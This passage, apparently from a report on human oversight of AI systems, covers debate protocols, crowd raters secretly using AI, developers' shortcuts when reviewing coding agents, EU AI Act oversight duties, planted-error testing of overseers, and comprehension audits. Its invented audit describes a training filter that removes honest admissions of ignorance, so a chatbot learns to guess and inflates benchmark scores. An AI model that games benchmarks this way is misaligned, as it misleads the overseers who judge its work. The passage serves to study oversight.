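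Sandwiching also depends on experts who are better than the model, and they are getting harder to find. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that specialists with doctorates score about 65% on one set of science questions, while the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. On questions like these, experts can no longer provide the standard for judging answers. Researchers can still use questions with known answers, but then they are studying how people handle problems that have already been solved.

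### When the raters use AI themselves

A rating scheme also depends on the ratings coming from people. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people were doing the writing in paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small fees. In June 2023 they paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries. They had trained a detector on earlier human summaries of the same abstracts and on ChatGPT summaries.

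The detector labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 at a 98% threshold. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore estimate that workers used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. Because the sample is small, the range widens to 20% to 61% when margins of error are included.

The researchers used keystroke records to check the detector. Workers pasted in text for 41 of the summaries and typed the other five from start to finish, and the detector labelled all five as human. That is reassuring, but five cases are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 45%. The detector's 99% accuracy in a separate test on summaries of known origin is better evidence. The researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the share of AI-assisted work may be lower for other tasks.

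Newer evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which may mean that the others had missed it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey themselves. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a rival platform, admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

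Of these 100 researchers, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate models' output and 38 had used them to train models. Six of the 44 who noticed AI-written answers kept them in the data with no special treatment.

All these figures are about writing. Raters who only choose between two answers have less to gain from a chatbot because choosing is already quick, but they also leave no prose for a detector to examine. The share of preference ratings that come from AI could therefore be much lower or much higher than a third.

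People's ratings can also move towards a model's when they use AI openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these assisted labels, which it had influenced, raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

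Hidden AI use can make data better on average and worse where it matters most. Suppose three raters each choose the correct answer 70% of the time and the majority decides. If they work independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. Now let one of them copy a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. When the chatbot is right, the majority is right 91% of the time. When it is wrong, both of the other raters have to be right to outvote it, and the majority's accuracy falls to 49%. Overall accuracy rises to 89%, so a developer who checked a random sample would be pleased. But the reason for paying people was to correct the model's errors, and on those questions the panel has become much worse. (This assumes that questions the chatbot gets wrong are no harder than usual for people.)

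A developer who needs human judgement could have some raters work in a supervised room, as universities do with exams, and compare their ratings with those from raters working at home. The developer would have to pay for the room, but the comparison would show how well home ratings labelled "human" reflect human judgement.

### Whether a judge needs to understand the work

Osano argues that checking is easy only where a quick test exists. Suppose an AI system claims that (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), meaning that multiplying by the matrix only stretches or shrinks it. Multiplying gives (3, 3), which is three times the original, so the claim is true. A student who doesn't know how to find eigenvectors can confirm this in a few seconds. Osano calls such checks bounded. Other examples are putting a solution back into its equation and checking that a probability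 lies between 0 and 1.

No such test can settle whether exponential growth is the right model for a population or whether a proof step is valid rather than just plausible. Osano thinks judging these takes about as much competence as doing the work, and possibly more, because a convincing mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. He proposes that students delegate to AI only what they can independently verify.

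His main evidence about checking is a 2003 study by Selden and Selden, in which undergraduates were poor at deciding whether an argument proved a theorem and relied on features such as its format and symbols. This shows that people with a weak grasp of mathematics check proofs badly, but not that a good checker has to be able to write the proof. Many people can follow an argument they would never have thought of. The boundary between the two kinds of check also moves. Once someone translates a proof into a formal language, software can verify every step, and the human only has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, which can still be difficult but is much less work.

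Supporters of debate hold that a judge can decide well without understanding the whole analysis. Suppose an analysis has 1,024 steps, and one AI system says it is correct while the other says it contains an error. The second system must say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single step, which is all the judge needs to check. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that a judge who could directly check only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, could use debate between ideal opponents to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger.

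This kind of debate works only if the honest side can find the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described "obfuscated arguments", in which both sides can tell that a long argument must be wrong somewhere but neither can say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate that an honest system can win without locating the flaw, so long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is. They proved this for idealised debaters, and real arguments may not meet the condition.

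The judge must also be able to check the last step. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote the hidden story and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could easily check some of the most important evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate clearly helped AI judges when they lacked a text that the debaters could see, but had mixed effects on other tasks. These results fit Osano's argument rather well, since debate seems to work best where it turns a large question into a small one that the judge has some means of checking.

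In a debate about the eleven hospital patients, the two sides might disagree about whether the patients were still in hospital when the study ended, which the overseer can look up. Or they might disagree about whether patients who moved to another hospital probably recovered as quickly as those who stayed. The data can't settle that, so she needs to know something about why patients move. In either case, she doesn't need to know how to fit the regression, but she does need to understand what the two sides disagree about and why it affects the result.

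A hospital that tested its overseers with such debates could claim that they usually pick the right side when two AI systems argue, but not that they understand the analyses. Picking the right side would often be enough. It would not be enough when both systems make the same mistake, because the debate is then unlikely to expose it, or when a doctor calls the overseer to ask whether the result applies to her patient.

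### How developers oversee coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews in which Microsoft researchers asked 17 developers in July and August 2025 how they supervise these agents. Most of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

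Much of the oversight took place before the agent wrote any code. Developers kept files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, which amounts to decomposition. Hardly anyone watched the agent while it worked. Some noticed trouble only because a task was taking unusually long.

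Reviewing the finished code was harder. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent a long time working out how the code did it, because he or she hadn't written it. When an agent corrected a mistake, it might also alter other things, so developers felt they had to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that they used to cope:

- **Reading the plan instead of the code.** This assumes that the agent did what the plan said.
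- **Relying on tests.** Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One suggested that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- **Skimming.** They glanced at summaries, diagrams or the names of functions to see if anything looked odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said: "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

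The second shortcut is often sensible, because a test checks something specific and running it takes far less competence than reading the code. But somebody still has to understand the program's purpose well enough to know whether the tests cover it. The fourth shortcut is more worrying, because these developers trusted the agent most where they were least able to catch its mistakes. Under Osano's rule, they would delegate least there. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but leading models often make the same errors, so agreement is weaker reassurance than it seems.

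Not everyone worked like this. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, since colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes that they would throw away. Both choices are reasonable, because how well a developer needs to understand code depends on how it will be used.

The study describes what developers say they do, and the researchers did not test whether the developers' reviews caught errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, whereas current agents often take on work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reading every line is probably less common now, though that is a guess.

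### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act is the main law that sets requirements for overseers' competence. The requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, as well as systems that grade students. The two relevant articles place duties on different organisations.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, they must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

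- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- stop it safely.

A provider could do all this with clear documentation and a well-designed screen, even if the overseer never reads the documentation. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

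The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

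The Act does not specify how much competence is "necessary" or how a deployer should establish that someone has it. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers staff who use any AI system. Employers must support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26 still applies, but the rewritten Article 4 does not help in deciding what competence an overseer needs.

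More detail may come from two places. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft the Commission published in May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on compliance would follow. European standards bodies are also writing a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still in development when the Spanish AI regulator revised its own guide in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025).

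Writing a standard for understanding will be hard. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that an overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but it would not show whether she can tell when to press the button. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers supervise a system for a set period and record whether they notice and correct its errors. This would give much better evidence, but it is expensive, may not carry over to another workplace, and might need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a practical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

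Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how serious it is. They add that a person can intervene only if she understands enough to see that she should and has the power to do so, but they leave open who is qualified. Even a qualified person may struggle to oversee coding agents and other AI systems that act on their own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that overseers can follow what an agent is doing in real time. The developers at Microsoft and elsewhere had mostly stopped trying to follow agents this way.

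Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. One hospital might send its overseers on a half-day course and keep the certificates, while another might question each overseer about analyses they had approved. As the law stands, both hospitals could say that their overseers have the necessary competence.

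## Testing overseers with planted errors

A hospital can test whether an overseer catches mistakes by planting some in the work she reviews. This measures her performance directly, unlike checking her training certificates or logs. Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years, so there is unusually good evidence on how many planted errors a fair test needs.

### Catches, false alarms and d′

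Suppose a statistician adds one serious mistake to each of several finished analyses of patient data and confirms that a second set is sound. The hospital mixes both sets, unmarked, into the overseer's usual queue. The overseer approves or flags each analysis as she normally would, and has to say what is wrong with any she flags, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a catch. She learns how she did soon afterwards. If she approves an analysis with a planted error, the software must stop it from reaching a doctor.

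The sound analyses matter as much as the faulty ones. An overseer who flagged everything would catch every planted error, and the hospital would learn nothing about her judgement. A measure called sensitivity, or *d*′ ("d-prime"), takes account of both:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound analyses she flags. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If she flags sound and faulty analyses equally often, *d*′ is 0. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues consider a good description of monitoring an AI system. The measure assumes that each analysis gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it is, that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal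 width, one for sound analyses and one for faulty ones, and that she flags anything past a threshold.

If she catches 32 of 40 planted errors and flags 10 of 100 sound analyses, *d*′ is *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Two invented colleagues show why the hospital should look at the separate rates as well:

| Overseer | Planted errors caught, out of 40 | Sound items flagged, out of 100 | *d*′ |
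|---|---|---|---|
| Flags when an error seems likely | 32 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Flags at the slightest doubt | 38 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Flags only when certain | 20 | 2 | 2.1 |

The overseer who flags only when certain tells good work from bad as well as the one who caught 32 errors, but she misses 20 while the other missed eight. She may only need to be told that the hospital would rather have more false alarms. The overseer who flags at the slightest doubt catches the most errors but is the worst at telling good work from bad, so she probably needs training.

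These scores are rough estimates. With 32 catches out of 40, the 95% interval for her true catch rate runs from roughly 65% to 90%, and the interval for *d*′ from about 1.6 to 2.7. If the hospital requires a catch rate of 75%, it can't tell whether she meets it. Narrowing the catch-rate interval to about five percentage points either side would take around 250 planted errors.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

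At many airports, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4% of them. This is called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the threat. If it did, she examines the image again with the threat removed.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, forbade giving airport screeners any sign that a fictional threat image was about to appear. Each screener had to log in with their own identifier, and the system had to be able to store their results for at least a year. Screeners who score too low on these images have to retrain, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

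In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. Reliability rose with the number of images just as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The same formula applies to questions in an oral exam. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener, and 0.8 required 214. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

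The test became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth half-year it took 189. Average hit rates had climbed to around 90%, so screeners differed less from one another and were harder to rank. The data can't show whether the screeners had become better at the job or had come to recognise the pictures.

Buser and colleagues also checked screeners' scores against a task closer to the real one. In 1,184 covert tests, people working for the airport tried to get bags containing real prohibited items past the X-ray screeners, who caught 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

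That relationship is useful but modest, and it isn't quite a forecast, because the researchers averaged each screener's scores from the six months before and after each covert test. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017, that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. Screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of real items, so a screener who scores 90% on fictional threats wouldn't necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

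Buser and colleagues could not calculate *d*′ because the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke another rule, such as the limit on liquids, so screeners were right to reject them. A hospital can avoid this problem by including analyses it has already confirmed are sound.

### Pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots return to a simulator throughout their careers, often twice a year, to show that they can still handle emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. American rules require licensed nuclear reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. As with planted errors, the examiner knows what is wrong and watches to see whether the crew works it out. The main difference is that the crew knows it is being tested.

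It is much harder to tell whether these checks predict performance than it was at the airport. Real emergencies are rare, and people who fail a check normally retrain before they return to work, so nobody sees how they would have coped in an emergency. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* credits training with much of the fall in the fatal accident rate, from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. But aircraft, navigation and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from these figures how much the checks contributed.

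According to the same source, pilots still make errors in unexpected situations after extensive simulator training. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall by pulling back on the controls, which overrode the automatic safety system, and the plane crashed. One possible weakness of standard checks is that they are fairly predictable, so pilots can rehearse them. Some experimental evidence suggests that pilots cope better with a surprise after practising varied failures without being told what is coming.

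A hospital could test its overseers repeatedly and unpredictably. An overseer who passed in January has shown that she could find certain mistakes made by the AI system in use then. If the hospital installs a new model in June, its mistakes may be different, and she may have become used to trusting the output.

### Whom the test measures

Most overseers check work with the help of software, often an AI system. A good score could then reflect the overseer's ability, the tool's, or both.

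For some purposes, the AI and its human review need to be assessed together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, evaluating each system together with a rule for which of its results a person should review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This would help a hospital choose between the two systems, but it wouldn't show whether any particular clinician is a competent reviewer.

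*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the study that best separates the contributions of people and AI. The researchers asked online workers without special training in fact-checking to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

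The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Taking the majority view of several raters raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human answers for those sentences and AI answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct answers over the AI alone.

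### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters nine different kinds of AI help with the sentences the AI was unsure about. These are the results for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
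| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is not a published figure but follows from the other numbers in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdict tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw only the quoted evidence had to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations could still help when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. It was also the only kind that significantly improved overall accuracy, although its small lead over the full explanation and verdict could be due to chance.

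Other plausible remedies helped less. One group saw the AI argue for both answers, as in a short debate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people without help, perhaps because they had so much to read. All the raters with AI help saw warnings that it might be misleading, but neither the warnings nor a bonus for accuracy stopped raters from following wrong verdicts. A hospital therefore seems unlikely to prevent over-reliance just by reminding its overseers to be careful.

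Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, and again used the AI's answers where it was confident. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters without help averaged 82.7% accuracy, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped raters in that round, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score made them less accurate. A hospital can't assume that a screen design that helps new overseers will help experienced ones.

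The exact percentages probably won't carry over to current systems. The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, the AI fact-checker is old, and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit. With a current model, untrained raters might help much less, or only on sentences that the model's confidence score doesn't single out.

### When people and AI work together

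Other experiments suggest that adding a person does not always help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (SD) better than people working alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

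The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 SD on average. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 SD worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments used an AI system with 73% accuracy on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
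| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference on average, which fits what Jain and colleagues found with most kinds of help.

In over 95% of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as an overseer usually does. But the results varied widely between experiments, most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of answers, and the AI systems are now old. Even if AI has become better than people at most such tasks, an overseer is there to catch the few cases it gets wrong, so planted errors should include many mistakes that the AI would miss.

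### Testing with and without tools

Suppose the hospital has one AI system that writes analyses and another that checks them, both built on similar models. The hospital plants 40 errors. The checking tool can find 32 of them, such as mislabelled treatment groups. The other eight are like leaving out the eleven patients who were still in hospital, and in this invented case both AI systems miss them. (A current model would probably notice that particular mistake, so it stands in here for whatever current models do miss.)

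| Who checks | Errors the tool can find, out of 32 | Errors both AI systems miss, out of 8 | Total, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Manager alone | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Manager with the tool | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Statistician alone | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Statistician with the tool | 32 | 4 | 36 |

With the tool, the manager catches 80% of the errors, the same share as the overseer with a *d*′ of 2.1, but he adds nothing to what the tool found. This is clear from his unaided score of nine and the tool's own score, so a sandwiching experiment needs to measure both.

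Testing the statistician without the tool would not be enough either. Unaided, she finds six of the eight errors that both AI systems miss. With the tool she finds only four, because she twice accepts its report that nothing is wrong. She knows enough to catch those two errors but doesn't use that knowledge, as probably happened to some people in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

The choice of planted errors matters just as much. If the hospital had planted only the 32 errors that the tool can find, the manager and the statistician would both have scored 100% with the tool. In daily work, the hospital would probably run the tool first and fix whatever it found. The remaining errors would be the kind that both AI systems miss. The manager catches none of these, and the statistician catches half.

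The unaided test needs to cover only the judgements for which the hospital relies on the overseer rather than the software. If it also made her do arithmetic by hand, she could fairly object that nobody should have to work without tools they will always have. The hospital should supervise this test, as a university does in its secure lane. The assisted test should use the tools, screen and time limits she has at work. The hospital should repeat both tests when it changes the model or the tool, since either change could alter which errors reach her.

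### Unrealistic, rare and unknown errors

A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one because it looks out of place. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images containing fictional threats. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visual fault or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those with threats projected onto a bag. A screener who learns to look for these oddities can improve her score without getting better at finding weapons.

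An edited analysis can similarly show signs of the edit. If a tester changes one number in a table and leaves the text alone, an overseer can catch the error by noticing that the two disagree. Testers would do better to reintroduce mistakes that AI systems have actually made and rerun everything that depends on them, so that the whole report is consistent. The hospital could then compare each overseer's score on planted errors with how often that overseer had caught real errors that later came to light, though it might have to wait a long time for enough real errors.

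People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. Planting threats makes them less rare, which is one reason airports do it, but it also means the scores measure how screeners perform when they expect a threat every few dozen bags. They might do worse if the planting stopped. A screener who has only ever seen fictional threats may also assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

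Attention also fades during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload missed more fictional threats after ten minutes. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A hospital should spread planted errors across the working day, because results from a quiet morning may not predict performance in the last hour of a busy afternoon.

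Hospitals would also need much longer than airports to test each overseer reliably. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues met 345 fictional threats every six months. An overseer who reviews ten analyses a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would meet about 66 in a working year. If she needed as many as the screeners did for her results to reach a reliability of 0.8, testing her would take more than three years, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced its AI system. Planting errors in a fifth of her work would be much faster, but it would make errors seem far too common and take up a lot of her time. The hospital could instead combine everyone's results to assess the department as a whole, or give overseers many planted errors in a short test and accept that they will be unusually alert.

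Testers can plant only the kinds of flaws they know about, so a high score shows that an overseer can find those kinds, but a new AI system may make other mistakes. The testers may even have missed an unfamiliar flaw in an analysis they confirmed as sound, and an overseer who noticed it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Someone should therefore read her explanation before counting a false alarm against her.

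The hospital can get some idea of how well overseers catch unfamiliar errors. Whenever somebody discovers a new kind of error, the hospital could fix it in the live system and plant copies in the overseers' work before telling them about it. Their catch rate would probably overstate how well they catch errors that nobody has discovered yet, because those are likely to be harder to find.

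## Oral audits of the people who approve AI-made work

A hospital could also question an overseer about analyses she has already approved, as a university questions a student about her project. It would first have to decide how much she needs to understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. This is the least that a person in a particular role must understand for her oversight to mean anything while she relies on AI. Below it, she can still click "approve" but can't really judge what she is approving. A person above the threshold has three abilities:

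- **Verification:** she can find contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, however fluent it is.
- **Reconstruction:** she can rebuild the reasoning herself, under time pressure and without an AI summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** she can tell when evidence is missing or a case is too risky, and refer it to someone else.

Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. The hospital's overseer would have to notice that a report leaves out eleven patients, work out which way this biases the result, and recognise when to call a statistician. Lin and colleagues want organisations to check such abilities without AI help. For example, a software engineer might diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart containing planted errors.

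They do not measure the threshold for any job. Their graph of understanding falling as people delegate more to AI is an illustration and contains no data. They leave future research to establish what kinds of understanding oversight needs and which abilities decline under which kinds of automation.

The claim that oversight collapses abruptly at the threshold is therefore a hypothesis. It is plausible for a single emergency, which a person either can or can't diagnose. But an overseer meets many errors of varying difficulty, and she would probably miss a few more of them as her understanding declines. The idea of a threshold is useful even without a number, because to apply it an organisation has to write down what its overseers must be able to explain unaided.

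### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to enforce such a minimum at companies that develop the most advanced AI. They cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

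A comprehension audit covers one "contribution", such as an experiment, a new data set or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much AI did. Team members can divide the knowledge, as long as at least one responsible person understands each important aspect.

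The auditors would ideally be outsiders with long-term access to the company's code and records. They choose what to audit within a fixed budget. They might pick one contribution because it is important, another because its logs show signs of careless review, and others at random so that the company can track trends. They first study the work without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but must understand the work well enough to question people about it themselves. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they can drop the case and explain why in a short report, unless they picked it at random.

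The team hears about the audit only when the auditors are ready to arrange a meeting. The notice should be too short for the team to fill gaps in its knowledge, though Bodkin and colleagues do not specify a number of days. If the team does not meet the auditors in time, its contribution goes on hold until it does.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Team members can use software, including an AI assistant, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions, repeat each answer back to check they understood it, and ask follow-up questions. Repeating the answers should also help people who are nervous or speaking a second language.

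How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, where the team need know no more than the rest of the industry |

The last row deals with the objection that nobody fully understands how large AI models work.

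A team passes the audit if it answers adequately on everything the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important area or if the person who knew the answer has recently left. It fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about something central.

After a failed audit, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team shows that it has filled the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

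A team can pass even if its work is poor. In one of the paper's two fictional cases, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again under different conditions and reports only the second result. The engineer admits having no good reason for discarding the first. The auditors recommend more rigour but still give a pass, because the engineer knows what happened and can reason about it.

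This rule makes it safer for people to admit mistakes, but auditors may find it hard to apply. Another auditor could reasonably conclude that the engineer did not understand what a second run can and can't show.

### An invented audit of a training recipe

Imagine that a team of three has coding agents improve a chatbot's training recipe, which is the data and settings used to train it. After 60 experiments, the agents recommend filtering out the worst 12% of the training conversations and raising the learning rate, so that each training step adjusts the model more. The average benchmark score rises by two points, and the team approves both changes.

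Two auditors pick this contribution at random. While preparing, they read some of the conversations that the filter removed and notice that in many of them the assistant gives a short reply admitting it doesn't know something.

At the meeting, the team leader explains that the filter gives every conversation a quality score and removes the lowest-scoring ones. A colleague describes the five cut-offs they tried and why they settled on 12%. An auditor asks why the higher learning rate helped most with maths. Nobody knows, and the auditors don't count this against the team.

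The auditor then asks which conversations the filter removes. "Spam and garbled text," the leader says. When the auditor asks how she knows, she says it was in the agent's summary. The auditor asks her to show 20 of the removed conversations, chosen at random, and in nine of them the assistant admits it doesn't know something.

The leader thinks for a minute and works out that the filter, which favours long, detailed answers, has removed short, honest ones, so the chatbot may have learned to guess. Her benchmarks did not penalise wrong answers, so extra guessing could explain some of the two-point gain.

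| Area | Required depth | What the team showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Deep | Explained the filter's purpose and how it fits into training | Pass |
| Software behaviour | Deep | Did not know what the filter removed | Fail |
| Process | Deep | Explained how it chose the cut-off | Pass |
| Main findings | Familiarity | Knew the scores and how it had measured them | Pass |
| Analysis of results | Familiarity | Had overlooked guessing, but could reason about it | Pass, with advice |
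| Model internals | Limited | Could not explain the gain in maths | Not required |

The team fails overall, because the filter is central to the change and nobody knew what it did when they approved it. The company must hold back the chatbot while the team restores the honest replies, retrains the model and adds a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. The auditors then question the team about the new version. The leader might appeal, arguing that the filter was a minor component and deserved a conditional pass, but the chatbot would stay on hold during the appeal.

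The leader did rather well by Lin and colleagues' standard, because she reconstructed the problem quickly and without help. Bodkin and colleagues want to know what the team understood when it approved the work. Both matter because her reasoning suggests that she could cope if the chatbot misbehaved, while her earlier answer suggests that the company may have released other work based on an agent's summary.

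### How many audits a company needs

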